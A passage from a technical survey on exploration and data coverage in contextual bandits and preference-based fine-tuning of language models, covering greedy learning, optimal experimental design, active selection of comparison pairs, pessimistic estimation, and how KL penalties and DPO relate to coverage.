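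If an arm is worse in every context, a good learner should sample it less and less, so its eigenvalue grows too slowly to pass the test and Greedy-First always switches. Bastani and colleagues see some value in this because the failed test identifies the arm, and the person in charge can decide whether to test it further or drop it. But the test requires accurate estimates in every direction for every arm, which is more than low regret requires.

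### Greedy learning on real data

In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) ran the largest comparison of these methods, on 524 public datasets. They turned classification problems into bandits by treating the labels as actions and revealing the loss only for the label the learner chose. RegCB, an optimistic method built on regression, did best overall. A greedy learner was a close second and often beat algorithms that explore deliberately. According to Bastani and colleagues, the greedy learner outperformed a wide range of algorithms on more than 400 of the datasets.

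This is good evidence that deliberate exploration is often unnecessary when contexts are rich, but the experimental design favours greedy learning. The examples arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and each label in a classification dataset is correct for some of them, so few actions are bad in every context. Even so, Bietti and colleagues found datasets where both RegCB and the greedy learner explored too little and a more cautious method did clearly better.

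They also mention that data from a greedy learner are unsuitable for evaluating other policies later, a drawback that regret does not measure. A greedy learner gives probability zero to every action it does not choose, so the density ratio is infinite for any policy that would have chosen differently.

A greedy system can also do well for reasons unrelated to its contexts. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that stop training when performance on a random validation set stops improving. The random split makes the fitted model vary, and Li and colleagues show that, for two arms without contexts, the resulting choices are equivalent to Thompson sampling. A KL penalty also adds randomness, which can help greedy learning from preferences. Good results from a greedy system are therefore weak evidence that its contexts satisfy a diversity condition.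 Li and colleagues add that it is hard to verify empirically whether contexts are diverse enough, and that natural exploration may fail when rewards change over time.

### What a diversity assumption can hide

Hao and colleagues call the assumptions behind the greedy results "brittle". Adding a constant feature violates covariate diversity. The smoothed analysis needs noise in every coordinate, and a binary feature does not have it. HLS avoids these problems, but nobody can check it directly without knowing which actions are best.

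Papini and colleagues prove that almost every problem with at least d contexts has infinitely many d-dimensional representations that satisfy HLS, so whether the condition holds depends partly on how a designer describes the actions. But their construction uses the true expected reward as a feature, so a designer can't carry it out in advance. Their algorithm LEADER is more practical. It starts with M candidate representations that all describe the reward exactly, computes an upper confidence bound for each action under every representation, and uses the lowest bound for each action. Its regret bound matches that of the best candidate up to a logarithmic dependence on M, so its regret stays bounded if any candidate satisfies HLS, even if the designer doesn't know which one.

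They also found that six of seven representations learned from a dataset of joke ratings satisfied HLS. This is encouraging, but the result comes from only one dataset, and they had selected representations that fitted the reward model closely.

The constant in a diversity condition can also hide a strong dependence on dimension. For contexts of length at most one, λ₀ in covariate diversity is at most 1/(2d), because the matrices for two opposite half-spaces add up to the full covariance, whose smallest eigenvalue is at most 1/d. The regret bound in Bastani and colleagues has a factor of at least d/λ₀², so it is at least of order d³ ln T when the margin constant is fixed.

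#### Logistic bandits without context diversity

Bae and Lee (2026), in *Logistic Bandits with Õ(√(dT)) Regret without Context Diversity Assumptions*, show how much such an assumption can hide, and how to remove it. In a logistic bandit the reward is 0 or 1, and a logistic function of θ'φ gives the probability of a 1. Earlier algorithms that achieved regret of order √(dT) with K actions assumed independent contexts from a fixed distribution and

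λ_min( E[ average of φφ' over the K actions ] ) > σ₀².

This is a quantitative version of the non-redundancy condition. It is the weakest of the five conditions, but it still excludes features that lie in a lower-dimensional subspace.

For feature vectors of length at most one, σ₀² is below 1/d, so the term d/σ₀⁸ in two of the earlier regret bounds is at least d⁵. With d = 100, that is at least ten billion, and the headline √(dT) term becomes larger only after about 10¹⁸ rounds. The bound in Bae and Lee has d^2.5 instead, which is 100,000, so √(dT) becomes larger after about 10⁸ rounds. These figures leave out logarithms and factors for the flatness of the logistic curve.

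The error bound for a single direction avoids a factor of √d only if the weights on the noise terms do not depend on the noise. Linear regression meets this condition, but in logistic regression the weights depend on the curvature of the loss at the estimate, and the estimate depends on the noisy rewards. Earlier algorithms kept this effect small by first choosing actions at random until the design matrix's smallest eigenvalue was large. They needed diversity because this works only if the available features span the space.

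Bae and Lee split the samples into two sets instead. The algorithm computes a rough estimate from a pilot set, then corrects it with one Newton step that uses only the second set. The curvature comes from the pilot estimate, so it does not depend on the noise in the second set. A new exploratory sample joins the pilot set if its direction is still uncertain there, and the second set otherwise. The elliptical potential lemma limits how many samples can join the pilot set. The algorithm therefore needs accuracy only in directions that occur, and a version of the bound replaces d with a measure of how many such directions there are.

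Instead of assuming diverse contexts, Bae and Lee assume that the environment generates contexts independently of the learner's past actions and rewards. Contexts may repeat, follow any fixed sequence or stay in a small subspace. Bae and Lee keep the standard bounds on the features, the parameter and the slope of the logistic curve. Their result shows that low regret does not require diverse contexts, but it does not justify acting greedily, because their algorithm explores deliberately.

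Independence is plausible when each prompt comes from a different person. It fails when the learner's response influences the next message in a conversation. It also fails against the adaptive adversary in Kannan and colleagues, who allow contexts to depend on the learner's behavior but require them to be noisy.

For linear rewards, an algorithm can attain the optimal rate without any eigenvalue condition. In *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, Yu and Oh (2026) assume only that the sets of available features are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and that the features, parameter and noise satisfy the usual bounds. Their algorithms also explore, but they update the estimate of θ only on the order of ln ln T times. Between updates, they choose actions by tracking the directions that the observed features have covered, which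 doesn't require reward data.

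## Designing exploration from known features

A learner that knows the features of every candidate action can plan all its data collection before observing any rewards, because the design matrix does not depend on them. With d features and n observations with unit-variance noise, the best plan keeps the standard error of every candidate's predicted reward to at most √(d/n).

### Dimensions that no candidate uses

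Theorems about such plans usually assume that the candidates' feature vectors span the whole d-dimensional space. This sounds restrictive but costs nothing. Suppose the vectors lie in a subspace of dimension m < d, and let the columns of the matrix U be an orthonormal basis of that subspace. Every candidate then satisfies φ = UU'φ, so

θ'φ = (U'θ)'(U'φ).

The rewards are therefore also linear in the shortened vectors U'φ, with an m-dimensional parameter, and these vectors span all m dimensions. The part of θ perpendicular to the subspace never affects a candidate's reward, so it doesn't need to be estimated. Hao and colleagues say they assume spanning only "for simplicity". Dropping the unused dimensions also tightens the error bound by replacing d with m.

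Ignoring the missing dimensions is safe only if they never arise under the final policy. Suppose a third feature in the router question records whether a response offers a refund. If no candidate offers one, the designer can drop the feature. But if the trained assistant later offers refunds, the data contain no information about the value of offering one. When the data are comparisons, the relevant space is the span of the feature differences between responses to the same prompt.

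### Barycentric spanners

The simplest plan picks d candidates and samples each equally often. If the candidates are chosen carelessly, accurate predictions can require many samples even when the chosen vectors span the space. For example, (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) span the plane, but (0, 1) equals 100 times their difference, so predicting its reward multiplies the errors in both measured rewards by 100.

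Awerbuch and Kleinberg (2004) introduced barycentric spanners to avoid this. A barycentric spanner is a set of d candidates b₁, …, b_d such that every candidate φ satisfies

φ = c₁b₁ + … + c_d b_d, with every cᵢ between −1 and 1.

A C-approximate spanner allows coefficients between −C and C. If the learner knows the reward of each spanner element to within ε, it can predict any other reward to within Cdε, a property that *Geometric Exploration for Online Control* (2020) uses to choose exploratory inputs for a control system. Independent errors partly cancel. With n/d unit-noise observations of each element, the variance of a prediction is

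(c₁² + … + c_d²)·d/n ≤ C²d²/n.

The squared norm per observation is therefore at most C²d² for every candidate.

Every closed and bounded set that spans the space contains a spanner. The d candidates whose matrix has the largest determinant in absolute value form one. By Cramer's rule, the coefficient cᵢ of a candidate φ is the determinant after φ replaces bᵢ, divided by the original determinant. No replacement can increase the determinant's absolute value, so no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value.

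Awerbuch and Kleinberg's algorithm finds a C-approximate spanner by swapping in a new candidate whenever the swap multiplies the determinant by more than C. With the other columns fixed, the determinant is a linear function of the new vector, so each search only has to find the candidate with the largest inner product with a given vector. *Efficient Kernelized Learning in Polyhedral Games Beyond Full-Information* (2025) gives the number of searches as order d²·log_C d for any C above 1. The algorithm never lists the candidates, which helps when there are too many to list, such as all the routes through a road network.

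Hao and colleagues recommend spanners for their bandit algorithm, which is sometimes forced to take rarely tried actions. If the forced actions all come from a spanner, the worst-case regret from this step need not grow with the number of actions.

### G-optimal design

Unequal sampling can do better than a spanner's guarantee. A design π is a probability distribution over the candidates. Let Σ(π) be the average outer product of their feature vectors under π, and let

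g(π) = largest value of φ'Σ(π)⁻¹φ over all candidates φ.

After n unit-noise observations in these proportions, the standard error of every candidate's reward is at most √(g(π)/n). A G-optimal design minimizes g(π).

Since the average squared norm under π is always d, the largest can't be below d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some design reaches this limit. In the form that Lattimore and Szepesvári give, the theorem covers any closed and bounded set of feature vectors that spans the space, and states that three properties of a design π are equivalent:

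- π minimises g(π);
- π maximises ln det Σ(π);
- g(π) = d.

A design with the second property is called D-optimal, after the determinant. The volume of a confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√det Σ(π), so the design that minimizes this volume also minimizes the worst-case prediction error.

The equivalence follows from moving a small share γ of the samples to one candidate φ. The new matrix is (1 − γ)Σ + γφφ', and the derivative of its log-determinant at γ = 0 is

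φ'Σ⁻¹φ − d.

If the determinant is at its maximum, this derivative cannot be positive for any φ, so no squared norm exceeds d. Conversely, if every squared norm is at most d, the derivative is never positive, and because the log-determinant is concave, no move of any size can raise the determinant.

This theorem also shows how one data distribution can guarantee a relative condition number of at most d for every target policy. Unlike a bound based on the smallest eigenvalue, this guarantee does not depend on the features' units, because an invertible linear change of features leaves every squared norm the same.

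#### The Frank–Wolfe procedure

The derivative also suggests computing a design by repeatedly adding weight to the candidate with the largest squared norm. The Frank–Wolfe procedure does this as follows.

1. Give every candidate equal weight.
2. Compute Σ(π) and every candidate's squared norm. Let s be the largest.
3. Stop if s ≤ (1 + ε)d.
4. Otherwise, set γ = (s/d − 1)/(s − 1), multiply all weights by 1 − γ, and add γ to the weight of the candidate with squared norm s. Return to step 2.

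This value of γ maximizes the determinant over all moves towards the chosen candidate. For k candidates, Lattimore and Szepesvári bound the number of rounds by order d ln ln k + d/ε.

Take the candidates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, in that order:

| Design | Weights | Squared norms | det Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.25, 2.25, 1.50 | 0.222 |
| After one step, with γ = 0.1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 2.00, 2.44, 1.56 | 0.225 |
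| Optimal | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 | 0.250 |

The optimal design never samples the combined action but predicts its reward as precisely as those of the other two. With 200 observations, the standard error is √(2/200) = 0.1 for all three. Sampling all three actions equally would take 225 observations to guarantee the same precision.

This small improvement grows when most candidates have similar features. If 99 of 100 candidates have features (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), sampling candidates uniformly gives the rare one a squared norm of 100, and the optimal design reduces it to 2.

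A design's proportions rarely give whole numbers of samples. Rounding up adds at most one sample for each candidate with positive weight, and some optimal design has at most d(d + 1)/2 such candidates. With 4,096 features, that limit is 8.4 million, far more than the 409,600 observations needed for a standard error of 0.1. For such cases, Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a better starting point, from which order d ln ln d steps produce a design with g(π) ≤ 2d and only order d ln ln d candidates.

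#### Designs inside a bandit algorithm

A bandit learner can also use designs to keep regret low, with a method called phased elimination. In each phase, the learner computes a design for the remaining actions, samples them in those proportions, and drops the actions that are clearly worse than the best. It then halves its error target before the next phase. Its choices within a phase do not depend on that phase's rewards, so it can use the error bound for directions fixed in advance, which avoids a factor of √d. With k actions, regret is of order √(dn ln(kn)), compared with d√n ln n for the optimistic algorithm in Lattimore and Szepesvári. They stress that phased elimination needs the same action set in every round.

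### Choosing which responses to compare

When the data are comparisons, the designer chooses pairs of responses instead of single ones. In the router question, the three possible pairs have feature differences A − B = (1, −1), C − A = (0, 1) and C − B = (1, 0). The optimal design uses each pair for a third of the comparisons, which gives every difference a squared norm of 2. If the designer never compares A with B and splits the labels evenly between the other two pairs, the squared norm of A − B rises to 4.

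Comparison labels are also less informative than unit-noise ratings, because the slope of the logistic curve is at most 0.25. Even if all three rewards are nearly equal, 200 comparisons give a standard error of about 0.2 instead of 0.1. Away from ties, the slope and therefore the exact optimal design depend on the unknown θ. Many methods replace the slope with a lower bound, which leaves an ordinary design problem over the feature differences.

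#### The case against uniform sampling

In practice, developers often pick prompts at random from a pool. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a case where this fails. There are N prompts with two responses each, and the better response always leads by the same reward gap. The feature difference is (1, 0) for N − 1 of the prompts and (−½, √3/2) for the last one. The true parameter is

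θ = α·(½, √3/2), with α = 2 ln(N − 1).

If a learner samples T times uniformly from N prompts, then with probability at least 1 − 2T/N it never draws the last prompt and every label favours the better response. The maximum-likelihood estimate, restricted to length α, is then (α, 0). It ranks the responses correctly for every prompt except the last, where it predicts a difference of −α/2 and the true difference is α/2. For 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, this happens with probability at least 0.9, and the loss on the last prompt is about 9.2. An optimal design would assign half its labels to that prompt.

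The example depends on measuring performance by the largest loss over all prompts, as Das and colleagues do. Averaged over the 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than 0.001. The example also applies only when there are far fewer labels than prompts, so it does not show that uniform sampling fails at every labeling budget.

Their alternative, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses queries one at a time. In each round it computes the covariance-weighted norm of every available feature difference, with past comparisons weighted by the estimated slope, and queries the pair with the largest. The final policy averages the estimates from all rounds and picks the best response under that average. The difference that decides any of its choices never had a larger norm than the pair APO queried, so the elliptical potential lemma bounds the loss for every prompt. Up to logarithms and factors for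 the length of θ, the bound is of order

d·√(q/T),

where q is one over the smallest slope. If reward differences can reach 5, q is about 150.

Das and colleagues also tested a batch version of APO. On film reviews, a GPT-2 reward model trained on the 5% of samples that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the policy trained with APO beat the one trained with random selection in 60% of cases. The dialogue result may overstate the benefit, because they built a training set with many near-ties to show why selection matters. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the responses.

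#### Planning before any labels arrive

APO's theoretical version needs a label before it can choose the next pair, but human labelling usually happens in batches. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, therefore choose all the pairs in advance. They collect the feature differences from all prompts into one set, run Frank–Wolfe on it, and send each pair for labelling in proportion to the weight Frank–Wolfe assigns it. After T labels, the largest loss over prompts is of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors, provided that T is at least d². They also prove a lower bound of the same order for any way of selecting pairs, though the constant is 30 in the upper bound and about 0.0017 in the lower.

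The guarantee requires knowing all the prompts in advance. Scheid and colleagues prove that if an adversary reveals each prompt's responses one round at a time, no algorithm can make the largest loss shrink to zero. For instance, the last prompt may depend on a direction that no earlier prompt contained, and one noisy label is not enough to estimate that direction's effect. An optimistic bandit algorithm can still perform well on the same sequence because one bad round adds little to total regret.

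Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extend the theory to lists, where a person rates or ranks K answers to one question. They replace each feature vector with a matrix A that has one column per item, or per pair of items for rankings. Their version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem states that the best design brings the largest value of

trace(A'Σ(π)⁻¹A)

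down to exactly d. For ratings, the squared prediction error summed over any list is then of order d²/n after n queries. They contrast this with L lists of which only one contains a certain feature. Uniform sampling queries that list n/L times on average, and the same proof gives only order dL/n. For 36 features and 2,000 lists, that bound is about 56 times larger.

Their method, called Dope, also did well in simulations. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, APO, the closest competitor, reached its lowest ranking loss after 500 queries, and Dope matched that loss after 150. On Anthropic data, Dope needed 300 queries to match what the closest baselines, including uniform sampling, achieved with 1,000. But Mukherjee and colleagues generated the feedback from a linear model fitted to the real rankings, so the experiments show how much design helps when the linear model is correct.

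#### Precision where it matters

These designs make every prediction precise, including those that are already precise enough. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that G- and D-optimality consider only the width of a confidence interval and ignore its position. A wide interval that lies entirely above zero already identifies the better response, whereas a narrow one that contains zero does not. They propose a design that minimises the largest value of

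(covariance-weighted norm of z) / |z'θ|

over the feature differences z, with the covariance weighted by the logistic slope. This directs labels towards near-ties. Since the ratio depends on θ, their algorithms have to adapt as labels arrive.

They aim to rank every pair correctly because they think a reward model should do more than identify the best response. If the goal is a policy that earns high reward, near-ties deserve less attention, because choosing the slightly worse response loses little reward.

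Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study how to choose comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They aim to improve the final policy directly, so their criterion gives more weight to errors in the parameter directions that affect that policy's KL-penalised reward. They prove matching upper and lower bounds based on this criterion. Because generating responses is cheap and human labels are expensive, they also suggest generating many responses per prompt and labelling only the most informative pairs. In their experiments on film reviews and Anthropic data, this used labels more efficiently than common selection rules.

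### Preferential G-optimal design

Methods such as APO specify which two responses to compare. Kim and colleagues instead construct a distribution from which a developer draws a prompt and then two independent responses, as in ordinary training on a model's own outputs. The information in such a pair depends on the centred covariance, so a standard G-optimal design over prompts and responses does not suffice. It could put all of a prompt's weight on one response, making both draws identical.

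Their preferential G-optimal design has two stages.

1. For each prompt x, find the distribution over responses that minimises the largest squared norm of φ(x, a) minus its mean, measured with that prompt's own centred covariance. Kim and colleagues prove that the minimum is d.
2. Subtract each prompt's mean under this distribution from its feature vectors, then compute an ordinary G-optimal design over all prompts and responses together. Keep only the probabilities it gives to the prompts.

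The sampler draws a prompt using the probabilities from stage 2, then draws two responses independently from that prompt's stage 1 distribution. For the router question with responses A, B and C, stage 1 gives each a probability of one third, and all three squared norms equal 2. The two draws produce the same response a third of the time, which wastes the label. The other draws fall evenly across the three pairs, as in the optimal design for pairs.

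Combining the stages costs a factor of d. Let f be any centred feature vector, S_x the centred covariance of prompt x from stage 1, S the average of these matrices under the prompt probabilities from stage 2, and M the average of ff' under the full stage 2 design. Stage 1 ensures that f'S_x⁻¹f ≤ d, which implies w'ff'w ≤ d·w'S_x w for every vector w. Averaging over the stage 2 design gives w'Mw ≤ d·w'Sw. Inverting the matrices reverses the inequality, so

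f'S⁻¹f ≤ d·f'M⁻¹f ≤ d·d = d².

Kim and colleagues leave open whether a better choice of prompt probabilities could reduce this to order d.

#### A guarantee after two rounds

The sampler is fixed before training, and Kim and colleagues mix it with the model's own responses. In the first round, half of the comparisons come from the reference policy and half from the design. They train the model with DPO, then repeat with the updated model in place of the reference policy. For bounded rewards, a batch size of order

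dR²/ε²

per round, up to logarithms, makes the error √((θ̂ − θ*)'S(π*)(θ̂ − θ*)) at most ε. Here θ* is the parameter of the target policy π*, S(π*) is that policy's centred covariance, and R bounds the length of θ*.

The design's half of the first batch limits the error on every response, so the updated model already covers the target policy well. Because of this coverage, the model's own responses in the second round make it accurate on the responses that the target policy favours. The bound contains neither the reference policy's coverage coefficient nor the smallest eigenvalue of the target's covariance, both of which appear in the bounds for DPO without a design. Kim and colleagues compare their method with an algorithm by Xiong and colleagues (2024) that needs on the order of d rounds and recomputes its exploration policy after each one.

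The theorem applies only when ε is at most of order 1/d, so it covers only batch sizes of order d³R² or larger. For 4,096 features, d³ is about 69 billion. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that a fixed sampler can replace a coverage assumption than as a guide to how many labels a large model needs.

### Where design breaks down

The Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound does not depend on the number of candidates, but computing a design requires finding the candidate with the largest squared norm, and nobody can list every possible response to a prompt. A spanner can be computed without such a list if a linear search is available, but no efficient method can find the text whose hidden state has the largest inner product with a given vector. In practice, a developer generates a pool of responses for each prompt and computes a design for that pool. The guarantee then covers only directions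 in the pool, and a trained model can write responses outside the pool.

Designing exploration is also harder when there are many prompts. Kim and colleagues have to solve a separate stage 1 problem for every prompt, and they leave open whether additional structure in the features could avoid this. Scheid and colleagues solve one problem for all prompts, but it can be large. With 10,000 prompts and 30 responses each, it includes 4.35 million pairs. Both methods need the prompts in advance, so neither covers a new prompt whose feature differences point in a new direction.

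Fine-tuning can change the features by altering the hidden states that define φ. Suppose the initial model gives responses with and without the warning the same hidden state. The warning then has no effect on the features, so the design does not account for it when selecting pairs. If later training separates these responses, the old labels may provide little information about the difference. Choosing pairs in batches and recomputing the features between batches helps, but the guarantee for the original design no longer applies. A design also does not protect against a reward that is not linear in the features.

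Finally, a design doesn't take into account how good the responses are. Scheid and colleagues consider this harmless, since nobody suffers when a labeller has to compare two bad responses. Apart from the cost of labellers' time, that is reasonable when they are paid to read the responses offline, but not when the responses go to customers who need help.

Poor responses can also waste labels, because a design that ignores the logistic slope favours long feature differences, which often come with large reward gaps and predictable answers. For example, if two pairs have feature differences in the same direction, one twice as long as the other, with reward gaps of 5 and 2.5, the design weights the longer difference as four times as informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the shorter one carries about 2.6 times as much information, because the logistic curve is much flatter at 5 than at 2.5.

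## Judging a fixed set of preference data

A developer with a fixed preference data set cannot add the comparisons it lacks. They can only work out which policies the existing labels support and choose a training method that keeps to those policies. Theorists seem to disagree about how much coverage this requires, largely because they measure success and treat the KL penalty differently.

### What each label contributes

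The error bound of Zhu and colleagues for the maximum-likelihood estimate is of order √(d/n)/γ in the covariance-weighted norm, where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the permitted rewards. Without a ridge penalty, the proof is short. Write Δ = θ̂ − θ, and let g be the gradient of the average loss at the true parameter. The loss curves by at least γΣ in every direction and θ̂ minimises it, so

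γ·Δ'ΣΔ ≤ |g'Δ| ≤ √(g'Σ⁻¹g)·√(Δ'ΣΔ).

Dividing by the last factor bounds the error by √(g'Σ⁻¹g)/γ. The gradient is an average of n independent noise terms, so g'Σ⁻¹g is of order d/n. The bound requires the γ from the proof, because the lemma's statement uses too small a range of reward differences. If features have length at most L and θ has length at most B, two rewards can differ by as much as 2LB, but the lemma as printed uses LB. With L = B = 1, the proof gives γ = 0.105, while the printed lemma gives 0.197.

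The slope also measures how informative a single label is. If the preferred response wins with probability p and the feature difference is z, the label adds p(1 − p)zz' to the information about θ. For a fixed z, that depends only on the reward gap:

| Reward gap | Better response wins | Information p(1 − p) | Labels needed to match one near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
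| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |

A thousand comparisons with a gap of 5 therefore provide about as much information as 27 near-ties in the same feature direction. Longer feature differences carry more information, though, so ties aren't ideal for every purpose. For estimating the weight of a single feature, a comparison is most informative at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

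A sensible way to judge an existing data set is to weight each outer product by the fitted p(1 − p) and look at the eigenvalues of the weighted matrix. The bound in Zhu and colleagues is much cruder because it assumes the smallest slope for every label and doesn't account for lopsided labels being less noisy. Even if every comparison had a gap of 5, the true squared error would be of order d/(γn), while the bound gives d/(γ²n), which is 150 times larger.

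A labeller who ranks seven responses produces 21 pairs, but all 21 come from one judgement. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's training did, still gives a consistent estimate, but their error bound shrinks with the number of rankings, not the number of pairs. In large samples, fitting the likelihood of the whole ranking gives an estimate with smaller variance than splitting it does.

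### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

A small error in the covariance-weighted norm does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues prove this with four responses to a single prompt and θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with a₂ |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with a₁, one with a₃ |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with a₂ |
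| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

The best response, a₄, never appears, but the comparisons of a₁ with a₂ are enough to estimate the weight of a₄'s only feature. The estimate of the first feature's weight, θ₁, depends on the single comparison of a₂ with a₃. With probability 0.27, that label favours a₂, the worse response. When this happens and n is large, the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ₁ is positive, so a greedy learner prefers a₁ to a₄ and loses at least 1. Its expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

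The estimate still converges in the covariance-weighted norm because the first feature has a weight of only 1/n in Σ. A fixed error in θ₁ therefore adds a term of order 1/√n to the norm, which goes to zero while the policy remains wrong. However, the example relies on a data set whose composition changes with n. If a fixed share of the comparisons involved a₃, a greedy learner would eventually get θ₁ right.

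Pessimistic maximum likelihood uses the same fit but scores each policy by its lowest advantage over a baseline within the confidence ellipsoid. Let f be the bound on the estimate's error, λ the ridge penalty, m the policy's mean feature vector and v the baseline's. The score is then

(m − v)'θ̂ − f·√((m − v)'(Σ + λI)⁻¹(m − v))

and the learner outputs the policy with the highest score. As with any pessimistic learner, the loss is at most the gap between the target's true advantage and its score. The true parameter and the one that gives the score may lie on opposite sides of θ̂, so

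loss ≤ 2f·√((m* − v)'(Σ + λI)⁻¹(m* − v)),

where m* is the target's mean feature vector. Only the target's coverage appears. Zhu and colleagues also prove that if this norm can be as large as Λ, no method can guarantee a loss below order Λ√(d/n).

In the four-response example, the norm for a₄ is close to 1 when the features of a₃ are the baseline. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of θ₂ is about 0.06. A learner that subtracts two standard errors may then choose a₃, whose score is exactly zero, and lose 0.1. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the learner will usually choose a₄. It avoids a₁ in both cases because one label gives so little information about θ₁.

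This is hard to do with language models because the penalty depends on a mean over all prompts, so the learner cannot optimise each prompt separately, and because a neural network has no simple confidence ellipsoid. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the regularisation already in use, which keeps the trained model near its starting point, may serve a similar purpose, and much of the later work examines whether it does.

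### What a KL penalty guarantees

The usual objective for a language model is

J(π) = average reward under π − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the reference policy and the KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) under π. Here β is the weight of the penalty, not the confidence radius of the earlier sections. The policy that maximises J is

π*(a|x) = π₀(a|x)·e^(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, both the exponential and Z lie between 1 and e^(1/β). Hence

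e^(−1/β) ≤ π*(a|x)/π₀(a|x) ≤ e^(1/β).

The upper limit is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 5·10⁸ at β = 0.05. A bounded reward and a KL penalty therefore guarantee that data from the reference policy cover the optimal policy, but this guarantee may be useless when β is small.

The limit does not depend on the length of the response, whereas density ratios can otherwise grow exponentially with length. If the reward for the whole response lies between 0 and 1, the limit at β = 0.1 is 22,000.

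This relies on the policy choosing every token itself. When a user's replies or other random events come between its choices, no such limit holds in general, as Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves. Suppose an episode lasts H steps on average and each step has a reward between 0 and 1. An event with probability p under the optimal policy then has probability at least

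e^(−2.75H/β)·p^(1 + 6H/β)

under the reference policy. At β = 6H, an event with probability 1% under the optimal policy could have a probability as low as about 0.006% in the reference data, as far as this bound goes. For an episode of H deterministic steps, the ratio could not exceed e^(1/6), or 1.18. Guarantees for single answers may therefore not carry over to conversations.

### DPO and responses outside the data

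*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO with the two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then uses it to train the language model on samples the language model generates. Both methods start from the same preference data and KL-penalised objective, and earlier work often treated them as equivalent. Song and colleagues prove that they need different coverage.

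DPO treats β·ln(π/π₀) as the reward and fits it to the comparisons. Suppose there are three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the reference policy π₀ produces only the first two. The DPO loss depends on π(y₁) and π(y₂) only through their ratio, so halving both and giving the rest of the probability to y₃ leaves the loss unchanged. But because π₀(y₃) = 0, the KL divergence becomes infinite and J becomes minus infinity.

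Part of the problem is that comparisons never determine the absolute level of a reward. Song and colleagues therefore make DPO's task easier by assuming that its implicit reward matches the true reward, including its level, up to a small error on the reference policy's responses. DPO can still fail under this assumption. If the implicit reward is 0.01 too low on both y₁ and y₂, and β is 0.1, their probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1), and the remaining 9.5% goes to y₃.

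The loss is infinite only if the reference policy gives some response a probability of exactly zero, which language models rarely do. If the reference probability of y₃ is 10⁻¹², a policy that gives it 9.5% has a KL penalty of about 0.24, not counting any harm from y₃ itself. The theorem also shows only that some policy with a good fit is this bad, and training may not produce that policy. DPO does have a guarantee under all-policy coverage, where every density ratio is at most C. If the mean squared reward error on the data is ε, its loss is of order C√ε.

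The two-stage method escapes the counterexample if its reward model has bounded outputs, which developers often ensure by clipping or normalising them. Let every predicted reward lie between −R and R. The trained policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on the learned objective, so its extra predicted reward, at most 2R, must pay for its KL penalty:

KL(π‖π₀) ≤ 2R/β.

We then need coverage only for policies within this KL distance of the reference, a condition Song and colleagues call local KL-ball coverage. The loss is again of order C√ε, where C is now the largest density ratio inside the ball.

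A small KL divergence does not ensure a small density ratio, however. Moving 1% of the probability to a response with a reference probability of 10⁻¹² creates a density ratio of ten billion but a KL divergence of only 0.22. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that C is reasonably small. An exact maximiser of the learned objective meets a stronger condition because its density ratios cannot exceed e^(2R/β). The assumption about the whole ball matters more when training stops before reaching the optimum.

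#### Two ways to repair DPO

Song and colleagues propose HyPO, an algorithm that adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from new responses sampled from the model, which need no new labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. This supports their explanation of what goes wrong in DPO, though the win rate remained below the one reported for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

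Shared features can also remove the problem. In another example from Song and colleagues, the features of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), the policy is proportional to e^(w'φ), and the reference policy gives each response probability ⅓. Any reward gap between y₂ and y₁ then implies the same gap between y₃ and y₂. If people's preferences imply that y₂'s reward is 1 higher than y₁'s, and β is 1, the probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ become 9%, 24% and 67%.

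Both responses in the data become less likely, including the preferred one. Practitioners had noticed this effect in DPO and found it puzzling. It is desirable here because y₃ is the best response, but only if the features are right. With an unrestricted policy class, the lost probability could shift to any other response.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Overoptimisation occurs when a model's true quality falls while its reward-model score keeps rising. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens because the algorithms use the data badly rather than because the data contain too little information. They blame the KL penalty, which they consider too weak to act as pessimism.

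Their coverage coefficient is the density ratio averaged over the policy's own responses:

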